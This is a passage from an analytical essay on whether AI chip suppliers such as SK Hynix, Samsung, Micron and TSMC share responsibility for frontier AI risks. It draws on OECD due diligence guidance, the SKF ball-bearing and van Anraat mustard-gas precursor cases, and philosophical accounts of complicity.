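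### Acting together and stopping supply

A maker might worry that a developer would go to a rival that asks fewer questions. The OECD encourages companies to increase their leverage by working together within competition law, which it says credible joint projects on responsible conduct do not usually break. It advises companies to consult the authorities when in doubt, be open about the project and include it in their antitrust compliance programmes. It also warns that openness does not make an anticompetitive agreement legal.

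SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron need to be especially careful because together they supply nearly all HBM. They could probably agree on a common list of safety questions. An independent body could collect each developer's answers and share them with all three makers, and each would decide alone whether to sell. An agreement not to supply any developer that gave poor answers would look much more like an illegal boycott. The three companies should also keep prices, volumes and customers' orders out of any discussion.

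Ending the relationship is a last resort. Under the 2018 guidance, it is appropriate after attempts to reduce severe harm have failed, when there is no reasonable prospect of change, when the harm cannot be undone, or when the partner does not act immediately on a severe risk. A maker would therefore not have to wait through years of failed talks over a danger such as help with biological weapons. The OECD also says that leverage often depends on a real possibility of leaving, so a maker that rules out leaving in advance weakens all its other requests.

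The maker should also consider who would buy the memory instead. Refusing a careless developer might reduce the danger without reducing the world's supply of accelerators, but only if the next buyer is more careful.

Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that companies in concentrated markets may have to maintain some business relationships. The guidance suggests that they then report the situation internally, keep monitoring the partner and revisit the decision as circumstances change. This allowance helps a developer that depends on one of three memory makers more than it helps the maker. In late 2026, a maker with many other buyers could seldom claim that it had to keep a particular customer, although its contracts might prevent it from leaving quickly.

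### What the suppliers have promised

Samsung Electronics has made the most specific promise about frontier AI. It was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models, set limits on the risk they would accept, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. The commitments cover the models each company develops or deploys itself. Samsung makes its own language models, but the commitments don't require it to ask what its HBM customers do with theirs.

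The commitments could still be useful to Samsung as a supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft made the same commitments, so Samsung could reasonably ask these customers how they set their limits and whether they have kept to them. SK Hynix, Micron and TSMC were not among the 16 signatories, but they could ask the same questions.

All four suppliers have human rights policies and belong to the Responsible Business Alliance, an electronics industry group. Its code of conduct covers labour, safety, the environment and business ethics in members' own operations and those of their suppliers. These commitments mainly concern how the companies and their suppliers make things, which the OECD's AI guidance leaves to other documents. Samsung's published AI principles of fairness, transparency and accountability are about AI that Samsung itself builds and uses.

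The companies' promises on downstream harm fall well short of the guidance, but their existing procedures are closer to it. SK Hynix and TSMC both check on their customers' plans before building capacity, and both have to comply with export controls. The OECD suggests adding checks on responsible conduct to the procedures that companies already use for export controls and sanctions, so neither company would have to start from nothing.

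### Criticism from civil society and unions

OECD Watch, an international network of campaign groups that monitors the Guidelines, spent two years pressing for stronger text in the AI guidance and was disappointed with the result. Its main complaint is that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and society. It also objects that the guidance does not highlight that repressive governments may misuse AI. It still values the six steps and recommends citing them in complaints and in advice to policymakers.

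The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic", meaning it does not tell companies which risks to prioritize. It chose this approach so that the guidance would stay useful as understanding of AI changed. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) argues in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that without concrete advice on particular risks, unions cannot use the guidance to show where a company falls short.

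The same problem affects hardware suppliers. A memory maker could work through all six steps, decide that data centres' energy use was its most important AI risk, and never ask a developer about dangerous models. A critic could say it had chosen the wrong priority but would struggle to show that it broke a specific recommendation. A longer list of harms might not have solved this, because OECD Watch and the unions mainly asked for more on human rights, labour and the environment. An example written for a chip or memory company would help more. The OECD has said it will launch an online tool with worked cases later in 2026, and OECD Watch plans to press for cases on the leading risks and types of company.

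## Two earlier suppliers of essential components: ball bearings and thiodiglycol

The OECD has yet to publish a worked case about a component supplier, but governments and courts have dealt with such suppliers before. In 1944, the United States and Britain pressed SKF, a Swedish company, to stop selling ball bearings to Nazi Germany. In 2005, a Dutch court sentenced a businessman, Frans van Anraat, to 15 years in prison for selling Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical that the Iraqi government turned into mustard gas. The pressure on SKF was meant to stop future sales, while the Dutch courts punished van Anraat for sales he had made about two decades earlier. Germany coped with a shortage of bearings better than the Allies had hoped, whereas Iraq had no other supplier of thiodiglycol after 1984. Neither case fits the memory makers well, mainly because both buyers wanted the products for killing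 people.

### How many bearings Sweden supplied

Bearings let the moving parts of a machine turn with little friction. World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids* notes that weapons from submarines to tanks, and especially fighter aircraft, needed them. They were a necessary input, as HBM is in a leading accelerator.

Sweden was neutral, but its neighbours were either under German occupation or friendly to Germany. Forecast International's *Sweden and Those Ball Bearings* (2023) describes how Sweden tried to appease Germany and, as the war went on, the Allies too. Almost all of Sweden's foreign trade was with Germany, according to Fritz's *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*. Sweden also sold bearings to Britain, and let the British use its territory to get the bearings past the German blockade.

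SKF's share of Germany's ball-bearing supplies was 58 per cent if one includes what its subsidiaries made inside Germany, and 10 per cent if one counts only direct exports from Sweden. The first figure comes from the economic historian Golson's *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?* (2012), and the second from Golson's 2011 working paper of the same title. For Britain, the two figures are 31 and 15 per cent. Golson thinks the Swedes would have found it difficult to withhold more than the direct exports, presumably because a factory in wartime Germany would have kept working whatever its Swedish owners wanted.

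Time magazine claimed during the war that bombing had left Germany relying on Sweden for more than half of its bearings. This is hard to reconcile with Golson's figure. If Sweden supplied 10 of every 100 German bearings before the raids, Germany's other supplies would have had to fall from 90 to less than 10 for those 10 to make up more than half. But the first big raid probably cut German output by about a third. Swedish exports could still have mattered more than their share implies if they included types that Germany could not easily make.

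### What the bombing of Schweinfurt achieved

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) examined the effects of the raids, using German company records and interviews with officials. About half of Germany's bearings came from plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers severely damaged these plants, and their output in September was 35 per cent of its level before the raid. If factories elsewhere kept up their output, Germany lost about a third of its bearing production (65 per cent of half).

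The Americans lost 36 bombers in that raid. In a second raid, on 14 October, they lost 62 of 228, and another 138 came back damaged. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The German government used the pause to put one official in charge of the industry, with first claim on workers and materials, and began to spread production over more sites. The bombs had done much more damage to buildings than to the machines inside them. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing where possible, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. By the autumn of 1944, bearing production had returned to its earlier level despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. Germany's air force accepted about 39,800 new aircraft in 1944, up from 15,600 in 1942, although the Survey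 suspected that some of the fighters existed only on paper.

An example with invented numbers shows why stocks and redesign made such a difference. A country uses 100 bearings a month and has 300 in store. If production falls to 67, the stock covers the monthly gap of 33 for about nine months. If engineers reduce the need for bearings by a fifth, the gap shrinks to 13 and the same stock lasts almost two years. Losing only a tenth of the supply, as in a Swedish embargo, would leave a gap of 10 a month before any redesign, and the stock would last two and a half years.

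Germany's war production therefore needed bearings, but they were not the input that limited it. However, the four months without raids helped Germany a good deal, so the Survey's findings do not show that it could have managed if it had lost Schweinfurt permanently.

Oil, by contrast, was already scarce. Thirteen large synthetic plants made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel, and three newer ones made the rest. The plants were too complex to break up and move quickly, and bombers attacked again whenever repairs succeeded. Monthly output at the synthetic plants fell from about 310,000 tons before the attacks to 17,000 in September 1944. Germany used up nearly all its stocks within six months, and tanks ran out of fuel on the battlefield. It took 22 attacks to hold the largest plant, Leuna, to an average of 9 per cent of its capacity.

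HBM resembles both the oil plants and the ball bearings. Like the oil plants, HBM factories are few, complex and take years to replace. If a maker withdrew, the gap would also last without repeated attacks. But Nvidia and Huawei have already redesigned accelerators to need less HBM, as German engineers did with bearings, and China built a stockpile that served the same purpose as Germany's. Losing a large HBM maker would probably hurt its customers more than the Schweinfurt raids hurt Germany, though at first the proportion of output they lost could be much smaller than the maker's market share.

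### Paying SKF to stop

In May 1944, the United States tried to buy the bearings before Germany could. According to *Swedish Ball-Bearings*, a newspaper report of the time in the Papers Past archive, the American envoy Stanton Griffis had permission to spend $30 million on SKF's entire output. He negotiated with manufacturers rather than the Swedish government, as part of a wider British and American campaign to end Sweden's trade with Germany.

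SKF also faced non-financial pressure. According to the same report, General Marshall had asked American agencies to investigate SKF's business in Philadelphia, which gave the company reason to worry about its position in the United States. Time also saw an opportunity further up the supply chain, because Turkey had just agreed to stop sending chrome to Germany, and Sweden got its chrome from Turkey by way of Germany.

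SKF finally committed in October 1944 to ending all deliveries to Germany, according to The Local's *Swedish shipments to Nazis may have been ransom for captured Swedes*. But a month earlier, an SKF director, Harald Hamberg, had told the company's European affiliates to hand over all their stocks on the continent to the German authorities. His reasons are uncertain, but The Local discusses an allegation that Nazi officials offered to free Swedish prisoners in exchange for bearings.

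The handover would have softened the effect of the cut-off, much as Samsung's last-minute shipments to China did 80 years later. German factories had also recovered by the time of the cut-off. The campaign eventually changed SKF's conduct, but it probably had little effect on German weapons production.

Governments can buy a supplier's output without having to prove that the supplier has done wrong. Doing this with HBM would be expensive, since Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 imply that Samsung and SK Hynix together earn about $65 billion a year from it. The purchases would also raise the price and encourage both companies to make more.

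### Van Anraat's deliveries to Iraq

Thiodiglycol has civilian uses, including in the textile industry, but a single reaction with a chlorine source turns it into mustard gas. The gas burns the skin, damages the lungs and can cause blindness. Iraq used it against Iran during their 1980–1988 war and against its own Kurdish population.

Van Anraat bought thiodiglycol in Japan and the United States and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries, according to *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010). The Dutch Supreme Court's judgment (Hoge Raad, 2009), which reproduces the appeal court's reasoning, gives the fullest account of the quantities. Investigators matched shipping papers to bank payments, and the figures for mustard gas came largely from Iraqi records that UN inspectors had checked.

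| Year | Van Anraat's proven deliveries of thiodiglycol (tonnes) | Mustard gas made (tonnes) | Mustard gas used in attacks (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | 0 | 233 | 35 |
| 1984 | 0 | 240 | 198 |
| 1985 | 193 | 345 | 238 |
| 1986 | 193 | 250 | 334 |
| 1987 | 367 | 1,000 | 793 |
| 1988 | 364 | 500 | 765 |

Van Anraat's deliveries came to 1,116 tonnes. Iraq had ordered another 1,825 tonnes from other companies, whose deliveries ended in 1984 at the latest. His deliveries were 38 per cent of the combined total, which the appeal court treated as his minimum share. He said he had delivered 1,400 tonnes, which would make his share 43 per cent, but the court used the lower figure because the documents proved no more. It added that his part in the supply would still have been important if there had been some undocumented British shipments.

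### What he knew

Van Anraat claimed not to know that his thiodiglycol was for mustard gas. The appeal court concluded that he had known since 1984, or 1986 at the latest. His Japanese trading partner testified that suppliers had warned van Anraat from the start that the chemicals could be used to make poison gas. In September 1984, the partner suggested a "necessary lie" about the cargo, and van Anraat proposed calling it a fuel additive bound for Trieste. He also had direct contact with the heads of the Iraqi plant that made the gas.

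The quantity of thiodiglycol was also evidence. An expert told the court that Iraq had no factory equipped to make textile dye or printing ink. A man who had been responsible for checking the quality of Iraq's mustard gas said that tonnes of thiodiglycol could have only one use.

The court reasoned that a country at war makes poison gas to use it, so Van Anraat must have known that its use would follow "in the ordinary course of events". He did not need to know which towns Iraq would bomb. He still wanted to send ten more containers in May 1988, two months after the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of civilians.

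Knowing that Iraq would use the gas was enough for complicity in war crimes, but not in genocide. The trial court acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because nobody had proved that he knew Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The appeal court considered a lower standard from Dutch law, which requires only that an accomplice knowingly accept a reasonable chance of the result. It found that the evidence did not meet even that standard, according to the same database entry.

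A related civil case also depended on what the supplier knew. The Dutch company Melchemie sold Iraq 1,850 tonnes of thionyl chloride, another ingredient of mustard gas, after orders placed between 1982 and 1984. In 2023, a court in The Hague rejected victims' claims because it could not establish that Melchemie knew, or should have understood, what Iraq was doing with the chemical. This account comes from *Appeal hearing in case against Melchemie et al. regarding mustard gas attacks*, a page by the victims' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, who have appealed. NL Times' *Court orders Dutch firm to compensate Iranian victims for mustard gas attacks* reports that the same court ordered another supplier, KBS Holland, to compensate five Iranians. But KBS Holland did not appear at the trial, so the ruling against it is weak evidence of how much a supplier has to know to be liable. Melchemie sold more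 thionyl chloride than van Anraat was proved to have sold thiodiglycol, so quantity alone does not explain why their cases ended differently.

### Whether Iraq could have managed without him

Iraq still had thiodiglycol from its earlier suppliers when van Anraat began deliveries in 1985. The expert calculated that if Iraq had used up this stock first, it would have needed van Anraat's thiodiglycol for its weapons by the end of 1987, or some months earlier if production had wasted more. The conviction named nine places, five of which Iraq attacked between April and June 1987. On that calculation, the gas in those five attacks might have come entirely from other suppliers.

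The expert thought this order of use was unrealistic. The plant kept its containers scattered around the site in case of air raids, and workers took whatever was available. They also mixed supplies to get the right quality, and the finished gas mixed again in storage tanks. Van Anraat's thiodiglycol had therefore probably reached Iraq's shells and bombs within months of the first delivery. The appeal court found this reasoning persuasive.

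Mixing makes it likely that some of his chemical was in the weapons, but Iraq might have been able to carry out the 1987 attacks without it. The court did not have to decide whether it could have, because under Dutch law an accomplice's help does not have to be indispensable, as long as it actually furthered the crime or made it easier.

Even so, the court treated the fact that he was the only remaining supplier as decisive. From 1985, all of Iraq's new thiodiglycol came from him, and the court concluded that Iraq's continued use of hundreds of tonnes of gas a year depended largely or entirely on his deliveries. This conclusion is reasonable even if the old stock would have lasted until 1987, because a government that expects no further supplies has a strong reason to ration what it has left.

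When the appeal court raised his sentence to 17 years, it noted that he had kept selling while many, if not all, other suppliers pulled out under international pressure, so he could hardly argue that somebody else would have taken his place. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted so long. In 2013, a civil court awarded 16 victims €25,000 each, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages*, and an appeal court confirmed the award two years later.

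If two HBM makers stopped supplying a reckless developer, the third would be in a similar position. Its sales would matter more to the developer, and the others' withdrawal would be a warning that something might be wrong. So far, none of the three seems to have stopped supplying a developer for safety reasons.

### How far the comparison with memory makers goes

Some excuses that failed van Anraat would also be weak for a memory maker. He was a middleman who neither made the gas nor chose its targets. The appeal court accepted that he had acted purely for profit, without sharing Iraq's aims, and still gave him a long sentence. It also wanted to warn companies trading in weapons or the materials for them that they could become involved in serious crimes if they were not more vigilant.

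That warning is hard to apply to HBM. Van Anraat could easily foresee the harm, because large amounts of thiodiglycol in Iraq meant mustard gas, and mustard gas in a country at war meant attacks on people. HBM normally ends up in machines that answer questions, write software or recommend products. SK Hynix knows that some of it is used to train frontier models, but informed people disagree about whether those models could cause a catastrophe and how likely that is. Memory makers also advertise what their product is for, whereas van Anraat hid what his was for.

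Both Germany and Iraq also intended to do harm. AI developers do not aim at catastrophe, and several have warned against it. They may still not be careful enough, but their intentions change what a supplier can usefully do. No condition on the sale of thiodiglycol would have made Iraq's use of it acceptable, so van Anraat's only decent option was to refuse to sell it. A memory maker can ask an AI developer for safety tests and incident reports, and both companies may want the same result.

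Van Anraat's case also differs in law. An international agreement had banned the use of poison gas in war since 1925, long before he sold anything to Iraq, and there is no comparable ban on training frontier models. SKF's trade is a closer parallel in this respect, since bearings were ordinary industrial goods with many peaceful uses. But the Allies wanted SKF to stop supplying Germany because they were at war with it, and they were buying SKF's bearings for their own weapons.

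If van Anraat had refused to sell, he would also have deprived the public of much less than a memory maker would by refusing. The appeal court found that Iraq used no significant amount of thiodiglycol for civilian purposes, so its civilians would have lost almost nothing. The accelerators that train a dangerous model could also help scientists find new medicines, and a memory maker usually cannot withhold its product from one use without withholding it from the other.

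The Dutch courts were judging attacks that had already killed thousands of people. Frontier AI has not caused a catastrophe, so nobody can yet blame a memory maker for contributing to one. For now, a critic can only argue that the company is helping to impose an unjustified risk. Unlike Van Anraat's prosecutors, the critic would have to show both that the risk is serious and that the developer's precautions are inadequate.

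## Whether bottleneck suppliers are as responsible as better-known ones

Suppose frontier AI development puts other people at serious risk and the developers' precautions are inadequate. Nvidia, the best-known hardware supplier, would probably deserve more blame for past sales than TSMC or the memory makers, because it designs the accelerators and chooses who gets them, though the difference would be one of degree. TSMC's and SK Hynix's obligations from now on would be closer to Nvidia's, because the industry would find them at least as hard to replace. The case against Samsung is a little weaker than the case against SK Hynix, and the case against Micron is the weakest of the four bottleneck suppliers.

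### Who rejects the supposition

Many people would reject the critic's premise. Some researchers doubt that current methods will ever produce a system that could cause a catastrophe. Others accept some risk because they expect large benefits, such as new medicines. Developers that warn of danger but keep building presumably reject the premise too, at least for their own work.

If any of these people are right, the charge of complicity fails against Nvidia as well as SK Hynix. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. If there is no wrong, a supplier has only contributed to a legitimate business.

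A narrower criticism of suppliers could still be valid. People who accept frontier development by careful developers can still object to a supplier that sells to a careless one, and people who are unsure about the risk can still think that a company earning billions from AI should try to assess it. In both cases the supplier's fault would be a failure to ask questions, which the OECD's guidance also tries to prevent.

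### How much a supplier contributes

The précis summarises a book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), in which Lepora and Goodin make an accomplice's blame depend on four factors: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for its own act, how much the act contributes, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a short guide to the book, combines them like this:

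blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they interact. Because of the first term, a supplier can be to blame even if it doesn't share its customer's purpose. The Dutch courts reached a similar result when they convicted van Anraat, who only wanted money. Responsibility, and therefore blame, is zero if the supplier acted involuntarily, or could not have known that it was contributing or that what it contributed to was wrong.

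The suppliers' best defence is that informed people disagree about whether the risk is justified. Even if it is unjustified, a memory maker that studied the evidence and judged the risk acceptable might have made an honest mistake. But Lepora and Goodin ask what the accomplice could and should have found out. That makes the defence much weaker for a company that never looked into the matter, and none of the four suppliers seems to have published an assessment of the dangers of its customers' models. Nvidia could offer the same defence, but it would find it harder to plead ignorance because it deals more closely with developers.

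A supplier cannot rely on its customer's excuses either. Lepora and Goodin discuss a case in which Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. An AI developer might argue that its rivals would have overtaken it if it had slowed down. Even if that partly excused the developer, it would not excuse a memory maker that had plenty of other buyers.

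The size of a contribution depends largely on how essential it is. Lepora and Goodin call an act definitely essential if every way the wrong might happen requires it, and potentially essential if only some of those ways do. For example, a back-up assassin is potentially essential because the first assassin's gun might jam. To compare potentially essential acts, they add up the probabilities of the ways that require each act and call the total its centrality.

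Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a developer could get the accelerators for a training run in four ways:

| Accelerators and memory | Probability | Nvidia | SK Hynix | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's, with SK Hynix memory | 45% | needed | needed | needed |
| Nvidia's, with other memory | 20% | needed | not needed | needed |
| Google's, with SK Hynix memory | 10% | not needed | needed | needed |
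| Google's, with other memory | 25% | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Centrality | | 65% | 55% | 100% |

TSMC has the highest figure because it packages both companies' accelerators. It also makes their processors, but this comparison covers only packaging. Intel could lower TSMC's figure from 2027 by offering another way to package the accelerators. The three figures add up to 220 per cent because one plan can depend on several companies at once, so they cannot be treated as shares of blame.

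Lepora and Goodin also think responsibility is weaker when other people still have many choices to make. After SK Hynix sells a stack to Nvidia, Nvidia has to choose a customer, the cloud company has to choose a tenant, and the developer has to decide what to train. After Nvidia sells an accelerator, only the last two choices remain. This makes the memory makers slightly less responsible than Nvidia. Their responsibility is reduced less when a developer designs its own accelerator, as Anthropic was planning to do when it approached SK Hynix.

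Suppliers bear more responsibility for contributions they cannot reverse. A memory maker cannot recall a stack from a finished accelerator and provides no later service, whereas Nvidia continues to supply software, which it could withhold. Long-term agreements and new factories are even harder to reverse, because they commit a supplier to years of sales.

The planning role separates Nvidia from the other suppliers more clearly. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it for pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. Nvidia decides what its next accelerators will be, and the memory makers mostly build to its requirements, though SK Hynix helps with that planning through its development partnership with Nvidia. None of the hardware suppliers normally plans a developer's training runs, although Nvidia plans the training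 of its own models.

### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, holds that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). In *Problematic Accountability* (2010), he applies this to the crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War, whom he holds accountable for the city's destruction even though one aircraft more or less made no difference to it. He would not accept a memory maker's excuse that the developer would have got its accelerators anyway.

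Criminal law sometimes works the same way. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), Kutz imagines someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools. That person can be an accomplice even if the burglar never uses them. Micron's position is partly similar, because a chip designer that buys most of its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung gains some security from having a third supplier, even in a year when it could have managed with two.

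However, Kutz requires an accomplice to take part intentionally, so a sale that happens to help is not enough. In his example, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike this, but is still complicit because of constant dealings with the company. The comparison isn't exact, since SK Hynix is a separate business. But Kutz includes contracts among the ways people join a common pursuit, and a multiyear partnership to develop memory, partly for frontier training, looks much more like joining in than a sale of standard parts does.

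According to Kutz, an accomplice in Britain need only know that their act will tend to help a crime, while the main American rule requires a purpose of helping it. If ethics followed the British rule, Nvidia and the memory makers would all have a case to answer, provided they knew of the wrong. Few of them would under the American rule, because they want developers to buy more hardware, but nothing suggests they want anyone to use it recklessly.

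*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) contains the objection to Kutz that if someone's actions don't help explain an event, it is hard to see what holding that person responsible for it would achieve. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, offers a way to count an action as a cause even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Suppose a measure needs three votes and A, B, C and D all vote for it. The measure would have passed without A's vote, but that vote still counts as a cause because A, B and C together were enough to pass it, while B and C alone were not. A memory maker can likewise contribute to the supply of accelerators in a year when its rivals could have replaced everything it sold.

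Katz admits that this gives a shopper only a weak reason not to buy, because one purchase among a million contributes so little. That reasoning doesn't apply to SK Hynix, which makes nearly half of the world's HBM.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on people's psychology, because some people can deceive themselves about their jobs without discomfort. She asks instead whether someone's account of their role fits the practices they take part in. SK Hynix would have trouble with this test if it called itself an ordinary parts maker, because promoting its critical role in AI to investors is inconsistent with denying that role when someone asks about the risks.

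### Why a shortage removes the slack

Most of the philosophical work on whether one contribution matters is about shoppers. In an example that Shelly Kagan made well known, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 makes the butcher order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know whether theirs will be the one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders.

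Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this kind of reasoning. Long supply chains have slack, such as spare stock and expected waste, which absorbs small changes in demand. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains that a shopper who knows about the slack can be fairly sure of being nowhere near the point at which a producer would respond. If the chance of triggering an extra crate is only 1 in 10,000, the average effect of a purchase falls from one chicken to 0.0025 of a chicken.

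Makers of ordinary memory had spare capacity during the glut of 2023, and HBM makers could have it one day if they build too many factories. Suppose buyers want enough HBM for 600,000 accelerators and makers can produce enough for 900,000. If a maker that can supply 150,000 withdraws, the others can use their idle machines to keep output the same. But if buyers want enough for 900,000 and makers can supply only 600,000, the same withdrawal cuts output to 450,000.

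In a shortage, knowledge of the supply chain therefore has the opposite effect to the one Budolfson describes. A supplier that knows it makes the binding input (the one that sets total output) can conclude that its sales almost certainly matter. If each accelerator uses eight stacks, eight more stacks allow one more accelerator. Chip designers can offset some of the lost supply by using less memory in each product, but they are already doing this to cope with the present shortage.

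*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) raises the question of how many people would have to change their behaviour to use up the slack. For meat, the answer might be thousands of shoppers, but for HBM in late 2026 it is one company. Even in a mild glut, when the other two makers could replace Micron, neither could make up for the other's withdrawal as well. Each maker could then say that withdrawing alone would be pointless, although a joint withdrawal would stop production. Kutz's principle is most useful here because it rules out that excuse for all three.

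Companies further along the chain have more room to adjust, however. Developers and cloud companies already own millions of accelerators and use many of them to serve customers. A developer that received fewer new ones could move some of the old ones to training. It would lose revenue and might have to train a smaller model, but it would not have to cancel the project. A supplier can therefore be almost certain that its memory adds to the number of accelerators, but much less certain that it adds to the danger. Nvidia is in the same position, so this uncertainty reduces the responsibility of both without making either less responsible than the other.

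### Comparing the suppliers with Nvidia

If suppliers are responsible because AI developers need their products, there is no reason to single out Nvidia. Developers can instead train models on Google's TPUs or on accelerators from AMD and Amazon, but all of these contain HBM, and TSMC packages most of them. Data centres also need electricity, circuit boards and concrete, though, so by this standard a power company would be as responsible as Nvidia, which is hard to believe.

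Counting only suppliers whose products are specific to AI excludes most of these others, because a power company sells to everybody, while most HBM goes into accelerators. But makers of bonding machines for HBM, such as Hanmi, also sell a specialised and necessary product. Anyone who holds SK Hynix responsible on these grounds should be willing to hold Hanmi responsible to some extent too.

HBM is specific to AI but not to dangerous AI, because the same accelerators also run ordinary services. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) discusses companies that contribute to crimes by lawfully selling generic goods, such as computer technology, at market prices. HBM is less generic than most computer parts, but an ordinary sale of it is still close to this case. Nvidia's accelerators have the same mixture of uses, so Nvidia can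 defend its sales on the same grounds about as well as its suppliers can.

Bottleneck suppliers can look more responsible than Nvidia when judged by the effect of refusing to sell. If Nvidia stopped selling accelerators, it would free a great deal of HBM and packaging capacity, and AMD, Google and Amazon could compete for it with designs already in production. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die takes about 16 weeks to become part of a shipped accelerator, so the first replacements could arrive within months. If SK Hynix stopped making HBM, its memory would be missing from the market, and on simple assumptions supply would take about two years to return to its old level.

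This comparison somewhat understates Nvidia's responsibility. To replace its products, rivals would need different processors, packages and substrates in enormous numbers, and customers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's products. For the first few months, losing Nvidia could therefore disrupt AI development more than losing SK Hynix would. Over two or three years, however, losing SK Hynix or TSMC could well reduce the number of accelerators more than losing Nvidia would.

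How well known a company is does not affect its responsibility. But critics have focused on Nvidia for a reason. It became famous largely by designing the machines that developers use and by dealing with the companies that run them, and both are good reasons to expect more of it.

### Control and the buyers' power

Nvidia could make some kinds of misuse harder, for example by designing accelerators that report their location or that work together in large numbers only with permission. A memory maker can do far less, because a memory stack stores and returns data in the same way whether it holds the weights of a dangerous model or a harmless one.

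Even if memory makers cannot do much through the product itself, they can still set conditions in their sales contracts. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with leading cloud companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both approached it. It could ask these companies for safety commitments. It has less influence over memory it sells to Nvidia, because it would depend on Nvidia to pass its conditions on.

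Nvidia might refuse, and it has considerable power over its suppliers. Samsung missed most of a product generation while it struggled to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's qualification process. A buyer that can keep a supplier out of the market can also punish one for making awkward demands, perhaps by giving it a smaller share of orders for the next generation. On this view, a memory maker is more like an employee who could lose the job for objecting than a partner who could stop the project.

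That was a fair description of Samsung in 2024, but it fits less well in late 2026. Nvidia has approved HBM4 from all three makers because it needs all three. SK Hynix has already moved some capacity out of HBM4 without losing Nvidia's business, and a maker that lost an order could profitably make ordinary DRAM instead. The makers' position could weaken quickly when the shortage ends, which is a reason to ask for safety terms before then. They also have some excuse for past silence, since Samsung could reasonably say that it had little chance of imposing conditions while it was trying to qualify.

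TSMC has less to fear from any one customer, since no other company could package accelerators in comparable numbers before about 2029. It still has a commercial reason not to use its leverage, because it doesn't want to lose the much larger business of making the processors. Using that leverage could be expensive, but TSMC is still able to do it.

### The moving bottleneck

If responsibility depends on supplying the input that limits output, it can shift from one company to another without either changing what it does. Packaging probably limited output at the start of 2025 and memory at the end. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis was identifying 3-nanometre wafers as the bottleneck. TSMC and SK Hynix were both expanding as fast as they reasonably could throughout 2025, so it would be strange to say that TSMC became less blameworthy as a packager during that year and SK Hynix more so.

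TSMC helped to make memory the scarcer input by building more packaging lines. If only suppliers of the scarcest input were to blame, TSMC would, oddly, have reduced its blame by helping companies to build more accelerators, and any supplier that wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to produce as much as possible.

Lepora and Goodin think blame should depend on what a supplier could reasonably expect when it made its decision. If they are right, much of the problem disappears. SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. When it signs a five-year agreement, it can therefore expect its memory to be the main limit on output for at least part of that time, even if wafers or electricity are scarcer in some quarters. Its blame for signing would not change with each quarter's supply figures.

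Under this approach, how much each decision to expand adds to TSMC's contribution depends on how many more accelerators TSMC expected it to allow. An expansion that relieves a packaging shortage allows many more, so it adds to TSMC's contribution even though it makes packaging less scarce.

One distinction between suppliers still seems reasonable. Someone who sells a bomb-maker the one ingredient he cannot get elsewhere contributes more than someone who sells him an ingredient he already has plenty of. The two sellers may have equally bad characters, but their sales have different effects, and each could have known that.

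A duty to act can pass from one party to another more easily than blame can. The duty to help a struggling swimmer, for example, falls on whichever lifeguard is on shift. A memory maker could do more in late 2026 than in 2023, so people can expect more of it now without condemning what it did then. If electricity became the main limit, more of that duty might pass to the companies that connect data centres to the grid. Their duty would still be weaker than that of a memory maker in the same position, because they serve everybody and many are legally required to connect customers.

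### Young's forward-looking responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was often the wrong starting point. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) discusses clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney, which had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, bought clothes through an importer, which passed its requirements to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many smaller factories and home workers. Young accepted that the factory owners were to blame for how they treated workers. But she argued that everyone whose actions help sustain such a system has a responsibility to work to change it, even if they neither directed it nor intended the result.

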